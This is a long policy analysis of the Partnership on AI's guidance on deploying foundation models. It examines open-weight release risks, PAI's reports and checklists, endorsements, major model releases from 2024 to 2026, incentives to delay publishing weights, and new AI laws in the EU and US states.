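OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than in previous releases to marginal risk, meaning how much the model would add to existing malicious capabilities, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to draw out its most dangerous abilities, then compared it with closed models and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528,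 Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so the comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

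Both sides can use these figures. One can argue that the model adds little to what was already available, while the other can point out that several open models, which nobody can withdraw, approach expert performance on a dangerous subject. A threshold would have helped to decide between these arguments, but PAI had not supplied one.

In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. They weigh openness against its marginal risks throughout, and they leave out the risk of losing control of AI systems because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But they argue that the same dangerous capability should trigger concern sooner in an open model, since a closed developer's restrictions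 reduce some of the risk.

Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the danger of deliberate misuse among well-resourced groups. This favours openness at the frontier because fewer people could misuse the models, although those who could are the ones able to do the most damage. They also report that ordinary retraining on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, a risk that a comparison of malicious uses would not cover.

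This work suggests a condition PAI could have set instead of "adequate safeguards". Before publishing a frontier model's weights, a developer would have to show independent evaluators that even a version trained for misuse adds little to what people can already obtain. The test would be expensive, and the field would still have to agree on what "little" means, but developers would know what to show and to whom.

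### The workshop and the July 2024 report

For its revision, PAI turned instead to the question of who besides the original developer could reduce the risks of open models. It held a workshop on this question on 11 April 2024 with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) reported the results that July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. They thanked participants and reviewers from both sides of the dispute, including Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman of Stanford and Aviv Ovadya, one of Seger's co-authors. They also cited the Stanford brief in support of evidence-based risk assessment, but did not comment on its description of PAI's guidance.

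GitHub had a stake in the outcome because it hosts code and components for a great many AI projects. In its account of the workshop, *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub argued that policymakers often understand companies that control the whole process better than they understand open collaborations. The July report was partly meant to correct this by mapping who does what.

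The 15 measures that PAI used in its November checklist for open models first appeared in this report. More than one party can be mainly responsible for a measure.

| Who | Examples in the report | Measures with main responsibility | A typical duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Meta, Google, Mistral | 12 | Test whether others could retrain the model for misuse |
| Model adapters, who retrain models for particular purposes | Databricks, the makers of Vicuna | 1 | Add safety measures suited to the new purpose |
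| Hosting services | GitHub, Hugging Face, Civitai | 5 | Moderate the models that people upload |
| Application developers | Midjourney | 6 | Filter content and act on reports of misuse |

For example, several parties should share the work of countering sexual images made without consent. The provider screens its training data for harmful material. The provider and anyone who adapts the model add filters, and the hosting service takes action against versions built to produce such images. Application developers offer ways to detect and report the images, and social media companies limit their spread. Each step can fail, but several still work after the weights are public and the original developer has lost control.

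The change was useful but smaller than it sounds, because providers still have main responsibility for 12 of the 15 measures, including every one that has to happen before the weights are released. Adapters have the weakest role, even though they are the most likely to change how a model behaves. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that when so many parties share responsibility, some duties can be neglected. Spreading duties also does little about someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately, because that person doesn't need any of the other parties.

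The report is more open-ended about future models. It describes a staged release that starts with trusted partners, widens to researchers and finally reaches the public, with evidence of safety at each step. A developer could also withhold the weights but publish other parts of a model, such as its design or testing tools. The report adds that even a limited release can leak.

Srikumar and colleagues compared the debate with the one over encrypted messaging, where studies had found that companies could often reduce abuse without reading messages. The comparison is imperfect because a messaging company can still close an abusive account, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

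They acknowledged that thresholds that might weigh against open release were "not yet articulated", although governments and companies had made shared thresholds a priority at a summit in Seoul that May. In a note to that sentence, they offered a narrower version of PAI's advice on frontier models as a partial answer. According to the note, developers should begin with restricted access if their frontier models show exceptional self-learning "or" can act directly in the real world. The "or" suggests that either feature is enough, which the November checklist for open models leaves unclear. Like the checklist, the note does not mention capability or scale.

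NTIA published its report on 30 July. Two weeks later, PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, and Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, welcomed its support for open models and called AI "too important to be developed in secret" in *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (Finlay and Surman, 2024). Their article does not mention the exception for frontier models. This does not contradict PAI's guidance, which recommends only a delay, but someone who read only the article would not learn that PAI had recommended one.

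### The November checklists and the live page

In November 2024 the Partnership on AI published three checklists for scenarios that it said "warrant distinct governance approaches". They cover frontier models with restricted access, frontier models in closed development, and advanced models with open access. There is no checklist for frontier models with open access, which was already the only combination without a list.

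PAI did not explain the omission. One likely reason is that the April workshop concentrated on "state-of-the-art" open models and left future models to further research. The July report described these state-of-the-art models in much the same terms as PAI's advanced type. PAI may also have worried that a checklist for open frontier releases would look like permission. That is a fair concern, but a developer who ignores the advice to wait gets no help with making an open release safer.

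The Partnership on AI repeated most of the old advice under staged release in its checklist for advanced open models. Developers of frontier models may never look there, though other developers will read it. The wording is also softer. Providers "could" use a staged release, and the checklist does not divide its measures into baseline and recommended practices.

The same checklist's 15 measures also dropped a more important practice, deciding when a model should not be released. The Partnership on AI (PAI) kept that practice in its checklists for restricted-access frontier models and for closed development. A developer working only from the November documents would therefore be asked to set a limit on release if it controlled its model, but not if it planned to give the weights away. This was probably an accident, since PAI built the open checklist from the July report and the other two from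 the original guidance. Still, the limit matters more for open release, because a developer cannot take back weights it has given away.

PAI did not apply any of these changes to the three sentences. A copy of the website from July 2026 has them exactly as PAI quoted them to NTIA two years earlier. The notice of recent updates on the same page ends with the July 2024 report and does not mention the November checklists. The most recent post listed on *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, PAI's page for this work, is from 26 November 2024. In it, PAI said it would next work on agentic AI, systems that act on a user's behalf. The guidance already treats that ability as a sign of a frontier model, so the new work could have led PAI back to the question of open release.

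As late as November 2026, Tse and colleagues reported that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", almost the same words PAI had used in July 2024.

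## Who endorsed the guidance and what developers released afterwards

Eight companies had employees in the working group that helped PAI write its 2023 guidance, and senior people at several of those companies publicly praised it. However, PAI names no company that has committed to following the guidance.

### The working group and the supporters

The working group had fifteen members, according to the Partnership on AI (PAI). Eight worked for AI companies, five came from research institutes and civil society groups, and two were PAI staff. PAI also published statements of support from ten people, six of whom worked for technology companies.

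| Company | Member of the working group | Person quoted in support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jared Mueller | None |
| Apple | Jerremy Holland | Jerremy Holland, as chair of PAI's board |
| Google | Reena Jana | Reena Jana |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart | None |
| IBM | Joshua New | Francesca Rossi |
| Intel | None | Lama Nachman |
| Meta | Harrison Rudolph | Joelle Pineau |
| Microsoft | Jessica Young | Eric Horvitz |
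| OpenAI | David Robinson | None |

Membership of the group shows that these companies knew about the guidance and could argue for changes before PAI published it, but not that they agreed with the result. PAI asked people not to read the text "as representing views from the individual contributors or organizations". An employee could help improve the wording on red-teaming without having any say over when the company releases its next model. Taking part did not imply a lasting tie to PAI either, as Anthropic is not on its latest list of partners.

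All ten supporters had a role at PAI. Six were current or former board members, two sat on its steering committee for safety-critical AI, and two belonged to the working group. Their statements are therefore closer to a team praising its own work than to outside reviews. Eight of the ten appeared in PAI's October 2023 announcement, when PAI was still inviting comments on the text.

Several supporters praised the process more than the content. Holland said he was impressed by how PAI had brought different kinds of experts together, and Rossi urged the governments about to meet in Britain to learn from its consultation. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union called the work a critical contribution to public discussion, but also said that new regulation was urgently needed. Pineau came closest to describing a use for the guidance. She said PAI's leadership had been invaluable as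 "companies like ours" worked out the best approach to open and closed releases, which suggests that Meta was paying attention but doesn't commit it to anything.

PAI's website lists the ten statements under the heading "Supporters", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a list of adopters. A company can mention PAI without adopting its advice. In its model card for Llama 3.1, which describes the model and its testing, Meta names PAI as one of several consortiums in which it is active, but does not say that it followed the deployment guidance. A company could also use the guidance internally without announcing it, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a company that read the guidance once and put it aside.

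### A PAI framework that companies did sign

PAI had already obtained a firmer commitment to an earlier framework on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that people generate or alter with AI. It launched that framework in February 2023, eight months before it released the deployment guidance. The framework covers organisations that build the tools, create the material or distribute it, and its main principles are transparency, consent and disclosure.

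Organisations joined this framework by name. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media* lists OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC among the ten launch partners. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023, and Google followed. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action*, Microsoft said it "endorses" the framework, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said Meta was excited to join its supporters. Both companies took a position in these statements, which no company did in the ten statements about the deployment guidance.

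The framework was voluntary, but PAI "required" the 18 signatories to contribute a case study on how they had put it into practice. Claire Leibowicz, who led PAI's work on AI and media, explained this requirement in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*

PAI published the first case studies in March 2024. It released five more that November, with contributions from Meta and Microsoft (Partnership on AI, 2024). Some contain information that a company might have preferred to leave out. For example, Leibowicz said that Meta had labelled posts as made with AI and faced a strong backlash from creators who had made only minor edits. In the last round, which PAI introduced in *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, Google described its research on how prominent a label should be. Google was concerned that labelling some content as AI-generated could lead people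 to trust everything without a label.

The case studies are still weaker evidence than an audit, because the organisations write their own. Some are not about the supporter's own conduct, so the eighteen case studies do not show that eighteen organisations changed what they do. Code for Africa, a civil society organisation, wrote about a South African political party that had distributed an AI-generated video of the national flag burning. Leibowicz also said that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the framework when developing their policies, and that the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC had used it to write their own principles on AI. She had an interest in saying so, but readers can compare her remark about the broadcasters with the broadcasters' case studies, a kind of check that is not possible for the deployment guidance.

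The contrast may be partly because the two documents recommend rather different things. Labeling a video seldom delays a product, but a company that agreed to withhold the weights of frontier models might later have to give up a launch.

### The yearly case examples

On the website for its deployment guidance, the Partnership on AI said it would bring together a group to apply the guidance in practice "through yearly case examples or analysis", with public reporting. It also said it would share the difficulties and trade-offs that came up.

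The case examples do not seem to have appeared. Partnership on AI's *Workstream*, its list of output on the guidance, has six items: the launch announcement, an April 2024 article on open models, the July 2024 report and its companion piece, and two posts from November 2024, one about a workshop and the other on lessons for the European Union. None describes a developer using the guidance to decide on a release. PAI published case studies on individual companies in June 2026, but according to its *Resource Library*, these described how IBM and the services company EXL gather feedback from employees.

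In April 2026, the Partnership on AI (PAI) published its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which builds on its 2023 guidance. PAI reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers tell the public about the effects of their models. It looked at whether the developers share information on usage, support research on social effects, report incidents and violations of their policies, and share feedback from users. PAI split these four practices into 19 smaller activities (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

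PAI found moderate progress on incidents and policy violations among the leading companies and limited progress in the rest of the field. The public knew more than before about how people use AI, but still did not know how common serious incidents were. This was some improvement on the previous year's report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, in which Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collected some information about the effects of their models but generally did not share it. They also found little evidence that anyone tracked and shared how people were using open models.

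These reports are useful, and they come closer to holding developers to account than anything else PAI has done with the guidance. But all four practices begin after deployment, so a developer could do well on all of them even if it had published the weights of a dangerous model the day training finished. PAI also did not need a company's agreement to assess it. Smith lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the 13 developers, and neither is a PAI partner, so being included in the report does not show that a company accepts the guidance.

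### Listings and citations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Partnership on AI's guidance in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Users of the catalogue can describe how they applied each tool, but the entry for this guidance has no such descriptions. The OECD states that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools.

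*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that developers planning to publish a model's weights start with a closed or restricted release. They should publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period and they are confident enough in their management of the risks. The most capable models should get the longest and deepest evaluation. Barrett and colleagues call this approach consistent with PAI's recommendations for frontier models.

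Their advice is a little firmer than PAI's, because it allows developers to move to open release only if there has been no substantial harm. It also covers every developer that plans to publish weights, not just those with frontier models. Like PAI, they do not specify how long the restricted stage should last.

Barrett and colleagues describe their effort as separate from PAI's and say that it aims to "complement and inform" work such as the deployment guidance, so it is not a case of a university adopting PAI's advice. Anthony Barrett, the lead author, also sat on PAI's working group. The two documents word their warnings about decommissioning open models almost identically. Since the first version of the profile also dates from 2023, either group could have taken the wording from the other. The agreement shows that people in the same small field had reached similar conclusions, but it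 does not amount to two independent judgements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of AI companies, cites PAI's July 2024 report on open models. The citation shows that researchers consider the report worth knowing about, but not that any developer changed a release because of it. In a November 2024 post, PAI offered its experience to the European AI Office, which was then preparing guidelines for foundation models, and proposed its own guidance as an example to follow. The post is not evidence that the Office accepted the proposal.

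### What developers released

Companies have not said whether they follow the guidance, so the remaining evidence is what they have done. The table below lists some of the most important releases for PAI's advice, from developers inside and outside the partnership. The fourth column considers only how the developer released the model. A developer may have chosen a route that PAI accepts but skipped many of the other practices PAI lists.

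| Date | Model and developer | How it came out | Does the route fit PAI's advice? | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | Weights at once | Yes if advanced, no if frontier | Open models give developers control and are safer because more people can examine them |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek (not a partner) | Weights and hosted service together | Yes, as an advanced model | Openness costs little and attracts talented staff |
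| March 2025 | Gemma 3, Google | Weights at once | Yes, as an advanced model | Tests indicated a low risk of misuse |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI | Weights at once, after a delay for testing | Yes, as an advanced model | Even a version trained for misuse stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, Google | Selected security teams, then general access after 13 days; no weights | Yes | Google wanted feedback and better safeguards first |
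| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI (not a partner) | Own services for 12 days, then weights | Yes if advanced, only partly if frontier | Moonshot had cut hacking data from the training |

Llama 3.1 405B is difficult to classify because Meta and PAI used the word "frontier" differently. When Meta published the weights on 23 July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the model the first "frontier-level" open-source AI. He meant that it was about as good as the best closed models, whereas PAI's main test requires a model to be significantly beyond them. PAI had also placed the Llama models available in 2023 in its advanced type. If Llama 3.1 405B belonged there too, the advice to start with restricted access did not apply. If it counted as frontier, Meta went against the advice by not first offering it through a restricted service.

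Zuckerberg's reasons were partly commercial. He argued that openness would make AI safer, and that Meta should not have to depend on a competitor's platform. Meta also tested whether the model would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. It gave some teams the model and the internet and others only the internet, and reported that the model made no significant difference. Kapoor and colleagues had asked for this kind of comparison with existing tools.

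By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. This is close to PAI's position on frontier models, although many other organisations had been making the argument too.

gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In July 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests, saying that the weights could not be recalled once released. OpenAI deliberately trained versions of the model for misuse, using tasks related to biological threats and hacking contests. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "high" risk level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI said the results as a whole contributed to its decision to publish the weights on 5 August, despite a possible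 gain in biological capabilities.

These tests go further than PAI's baseline for advanced open models, under which developers should check whether others could retrain a model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI also tested how much harm the retrained model could do. PAI might reasonably count gpt-oss as the best example of a developer following its recommendations, but OpenAI cited its own policy and test results to explain the decision.

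Google has kept its most capable models on its own services and published the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. The largest version of Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters. Google said it tested whether Gemma 3 could be misused to make harmful substances because the model had improved at science, and that the results indicated a low risk. Gemma 3 fits PAI's advice easily because it was never near the frontier. Releasing only the weaker models also suits Google's business, since it charges for the strongest ones.

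DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that permits almost any use. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company lost little by publishing openly and that doing so helped it attract talented people. This is a general reason for openness and does not address the risks of any particular model. R1 lagged behind the best closed models, so PAI would have classed it as advanced too.

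If Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a frontier model, Moonshot AI began with restricted access, as PAI advises, but it is doubtful that cutting the hacking data was an adequate safeguard. The restricted stage was a normal commercial launch that anyone could join. Customers used the model for twelve days, which may have revealed some problems, but Moonshot did not limit access to people it had chosen to look for them.

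### Thirteen days with Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's launch of Gemini 4 Carbon is the clearest match for PAI's advice on frontier models, because Google chose who could use the model first. The model was especially good at finding and fixing security flaws, a skill attackers could also use to find flaws to exploit. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* that Google first gave access to some cyber defenders and planned to add other trusted partners gradually. Google said it would collect feedback and refine the safeguards before offering the model more widely.

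The trusted partners were to come from Google's Fairwind Program, and KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) describes its conditions. The programme is for governments and national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and large technology platforms. Applicants go through a background check. They may give access only to their own security teams, and they must log use and protect their accounts with a phishing-resistant login. PAI's restricted-access guidelines mention verifying users and limiting what they can do, but in less detail.

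When Google announced the model on 28 October, it gave no date for wider access beyond "as soon as possible". *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) reports that Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November.

It is debatable whether Carbon is a frontier model in PAI's sense. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. A one-point lead is hardly the significant advance that PAI's first criterion requires. But Google's teams had seen the model work for days at a time on large codebases, so it probably meets the criterion on carrying out commands and acting in the real world.

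If Carbon was a frontier model, Google's launch followed the order in PAI's guideline on responsible iteration, with limited use before full deployment. How much the restricted stage achieved depends on what Google learned and changed during it, and thirteen days is not long for security teams to find flaws in their systems, write patches and get everybody to install them. The delay probably also did little harm to Google's business, because its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached paying users only two weeks before, so most customers already had something new to use.

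### Why agreement does not show influence

Most of these releases fit PAI's advice, but that is weak evidence that developers were following it, because the advice to begin with restricted access applied to few of the models. Of the six models in the table, only Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro have a good claim to be frontier, and both claims depend mainly on the criterion about real-world action. The other developers could publish weights immediately and still be within PAI's guidance.

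The advice also described what several companies were already doing. In October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their best models behind interfaces they controlled, and all three had people in the working group. The Partnership on AI presented the guidance partly as a chance for developers to share and develop "emerging internal best practices". Barrett and colleagues also say they based their profile partly on measures that DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face had already taken. Where a company's conduct matches a document that drew on it, the company was already acting that way before the advice was published.

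PAI classed the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as advanced rather than frontier, so all four companies could support the advice on frontier models without changing how they released anything they had on the market. Meta would have had the most to lose from a lower threshold for frontier models, because it was the only one of the four publishing the weights of its leading models.

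Developers had other reasons to act as PAI recommended. A company that sells access to its best model loses revenue if it gives the weights away, whatever it thinks about safety. OpenAI also had its own safety policy. A month before PAI released its guidance, Seger and colleagues had recommended testing how others could modify a model for harmful purposes, so even if OpenAI borrowed that idea for gpt-oss, it may not have come from PAI.

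Comparing partners with other developers doesn't clearly favor any of these explanations, and there are few cases to compare. By Raschka's measure, two open models from PAI partners were 71 and 175 days behind closed ones, while models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were 64 to 130 days behind. A long gap may also mean only that the developer was slow to build the model, not that it held back a finished one. The restricted stages don't help either, since Google's lasted thirteen days and Moonshot's twelve.

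PAI may still have had some effect. The people in its working group went back to companies that were writing their own safety policies, and an argument they heard in a PAI meeting could have ended up in one of those policies without acknowledgement. Outsiders can seldom trace this kind of influence, and people at the companies may not remember where an idea came from.

The best evidence that the guidance influenced developers would be a practice they had little reason to adopt apart from PAI's recommendation. Staged release doesn't qualify, because OpenAI was already using it in 2019. The pre-systems card is a better candidate, because companies usually publish details of their testing at launch, not before research begins. If a developer had started producing these cards after October 2023 and credited PAI, the connection would be hard to dispute. PAI's own list of work on the guidance contains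 no such example.

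## Why the guidance never became a binding limit on release

A binding limit on release needs five parts. It needs a threshold that separates the models a developer may release from those it may not, and someone with the authority to decide which side a model falls on. That authority needs a way to check what developers report and a penalty large enough to deter violations. The limit also has to cover everyone who could release a restricted model, because one set of weights published by someone outside the rule would defeat it.

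| Part | 2021 white paper | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None; PAI listed features of risky research but set no cut-offs | None; PAI defines frontier models loosely and "adequate safeguards" not at all |
| Someone to decide | The conference or journal, after advice from a panel | The developer |
| A way to check | Reviewers and panel members read the paper | Outside testers and auditors, whom the developer invites |
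| A penalty | Rejection by one venue, though authors can post the paper elsewhere | None that PAI can impose |
| Coverage | Only work that authors submit | Nobody has to follow it, and several leading developers are not partners |

The white paper came closer to being a binding limit than the guidance did. Conferences already reject most of the papers they receive, and PAI could make its advice part of how they choose papers. No one has the same power over a company that wants to publish a model's weights. Hosting services such as Hugging Face come closest, but a developer refused by one service can use another or host the weights itself.

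### Voluntary by design

The simplest explanation is that the Partnership on AI (PAI) never meant to set a limit. PAI writes that its guidance "aims to complement broader regulatory approaches", and it calls even the baseline practices a "suggested" minimum. It also wanted a text that could change as models improved. Making the guidance voluntary probably made drafting easier too, because companies can let their staff contribute more freely when nobody will hold the company to each sentence.

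This explains the guidance as PAI first published it, but it explains the three years since less well. Voluntary guidance often becomes more binding when companies sign it, customers write it into contracts or legislators copy it into law. PAI had already collected signatures for its synthetic-media framework and required a case study from every signatory. It could have asked developers for something similar in 2023. Even a signed promise to explain any open release of a frontier model would have let outsiders check whether developers kept their word.

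### Partners who could not agree

PAI's partners wanted different things, which gave it a reason to avoid asking for signatures. The clearest example came before either document existed, when Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an ever smaller role in PAI, that it had not seen PAI change member companies' attitude or get them to consult civil society systematically, and that "radically differing views between stakeholders" had led to outputs it could not use. Access Now wanted red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never take that position.

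Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that reaching consensus among diverse groups takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said some corporate members had already made incremental changes and that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect faked video. She also pointed to PAI's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

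PAI's members were divided over facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft, both founders of PAI, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, both companies announced temporary moratoriums on sales to American police. PAI took no position in the dispute, so public pressure is a likelier cause of the moratoriums than PAI's influence.

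The resignation is weaker evidence about release than it may seem. An organisation that wants bans is likely to be unhappy in any body that works by consensus. When Access Now joined, it wrote that ethical principles must be matched with binding safeguards. PAI could also take a firm position. According to VentureBeat, it opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. That may have been easier because courts and prisons use those tools, and PAI's largest corporate members had less to lose.

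PAI's members all had a good deal to lose from limits on release, but a firm rule against publishing frontier weights would have hurt Meta far more than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The need for consensus explains well why PAI set the threshold for frontier models so high and left the conditions for open release undefined, but it gives no reason to think companies would have obeyed a clearer text.

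### Two developers and a request to wait

Whether developers follow advice that nobody enforces depends on what they lose by following it. Suppose two developers finish equally capable frontier models in the same month, and PAI advises both to keep the weights private for six months. The table gives invented figures for each developer's profit over that period, in millions of dollars, for three kinds of market.

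| Market | Both withhold | Only one publishes | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access is the main business | 100 each | 70 for the publisher, 60 for the other | 40 each |
| Waiting pays if both wait | 100 each | 90 for the publisher, 50 for the other | 70 each |
| Publishing first pays | 100 each | 130 for the publisher, 50 for the other | 70 each |

When paid access is the main business, a developer earns more by withholding, regardless of what its rival does. It earns 100 instead of 70 if the rival withholds, and 60 instead of 40 if the rival publishes. Both developers follow the advice to wait, but they would have waited without it.

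When publishing first gives a developer an advantage, developers have an incentive to publish rather than wait. For example, a developer might earn 130 instead of 100 by publishing if its rival waits, and 70 instead of 50 if its rival publishes. Both then publish and earn 70, although each would have earned 100 if both had waited. PAI's advice could therefore fail even if it persuaded both developers that everyone would be better off if they waited.

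Advice can change the outcome in the remaining market, where each developer wants to wait if the other will. Let *p* be one developer's estimate of the chance that its rival waits. Waiting then earns the developer 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*) on average, and publishing earns 90*p* + 70(1 − *p*), so waiting is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to wait or publish will publish, but a credible public promise from the rival could raise *p* to 0.8, and the developer would then wait. PAI was well placed to collect such promises, but it named no company that had committed to the guidance and so gave developers little reason to raise their estimates.

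The example also shows what enforcement would require. Where publishing first is profitable, the penalty must exceed 30, the gain from publishing while the rival waits. It is easy to see that a developer has published its weights, but it may be hard to prove that the model was over the threshold. If a regulator could prove this only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 60. If the penalty applied to only one of the two developers, the other would publish and earn 130, the one under the rule would earn 50, and the weights would be public anyway.

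Real developers meet again at every product launch, so they have more reason to cooperate than these figures suggest. But the figures also leave out the harm misuse does to other people. If developers don't pay for that harm, they may both prefer to publish even when waiting would be better for everyone else.

### Advice without power

PAI had no effective way to penalize partners for breaking a stricter rule, and it could not bind every developer. Partners were free to leave, as Access Now did, and one that left over such a rule would have lost little more than its place in the working groups. PAI would have lost part of its income. The rule also would not have covered DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which had never joined.

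Advisers can sometimes delay publication without this kind of power, as they did with the H5N1 papers, but a government funder backed those advisers. PAI might have found similar backing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to other developers and could have made the advice on frontier models a condition of their contracts. They would then have imposed a limit on their customers that they had not publicly accepted themselves.

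Even if PAI had wanted a binding limit and its partners had agreed on the wording, any company could still have withdrawn its promise to follow it. This explanation is harder to dispute than the earlier ones.

### Governments step in

Governments also took up the question almost as soon as PAI published its guidance. On 30 October 2023, six days after the release, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government. The G7 group of large democracies issued a code of conduct for developers the same day. In December, the European Union's institutions agreed on the AI Act, including duties for providers of foundation models. From then on, PAI had a sensible reason to advise governments instead of building its own system, and it did so in its submission to NTIA and its advice to the European AI Office.

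This helps explain why PAI published nothing more on the guidance's advice about open frontier models after 2024. It doesn't explain why the white paper never became binding, since for more than two years there was almost no other guidance in the field. Governments did not settle the question of release either. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day in office, and most of the rules that followed require developers to report and plan but let them decide whether to release.

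### What the new laws forbid

The EU's law goes furthest of those in force. Since August 2025, it has required providers to document their general-purpose models, which are roughly what PAI calls foundation models. If a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Models don't need approval before release, but the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The training company Enterprise DNA reports that the enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers work better for a model on the developer's own servers than for one whose weights are public.

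A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they define in advance. This is similar to PAI's baseline practice of writing down when a model should not be released, except that a regulator can now ask to see the criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

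The Partnership on AI (PAI) published its advice to the EU on 26 November 2024, twelve days after the first draft of the code. PAI's guidance may have helped the drafters, but they had other examples to work from. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also follow their own frameworks or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not prohibit any release, but if a developer's framework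 included PAI's suggested rule on when not to release a model, the developer would have to follow that rule until it changed the framework.

New York's legislature went further and passed a prohibition of the kind that PAI never wrote. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's legislature had also passed a bill with a similar prohibition, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

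The state laws also came under federal pressure in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Department of Justice, the Department of Commerce and other agencies to act against them (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Even so, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

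### A licence in all but name

In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to remove its Fable and Mythos models from public access by applying export controls to them, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI also appeared to be limiting its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of US companies at first, at the government's request.

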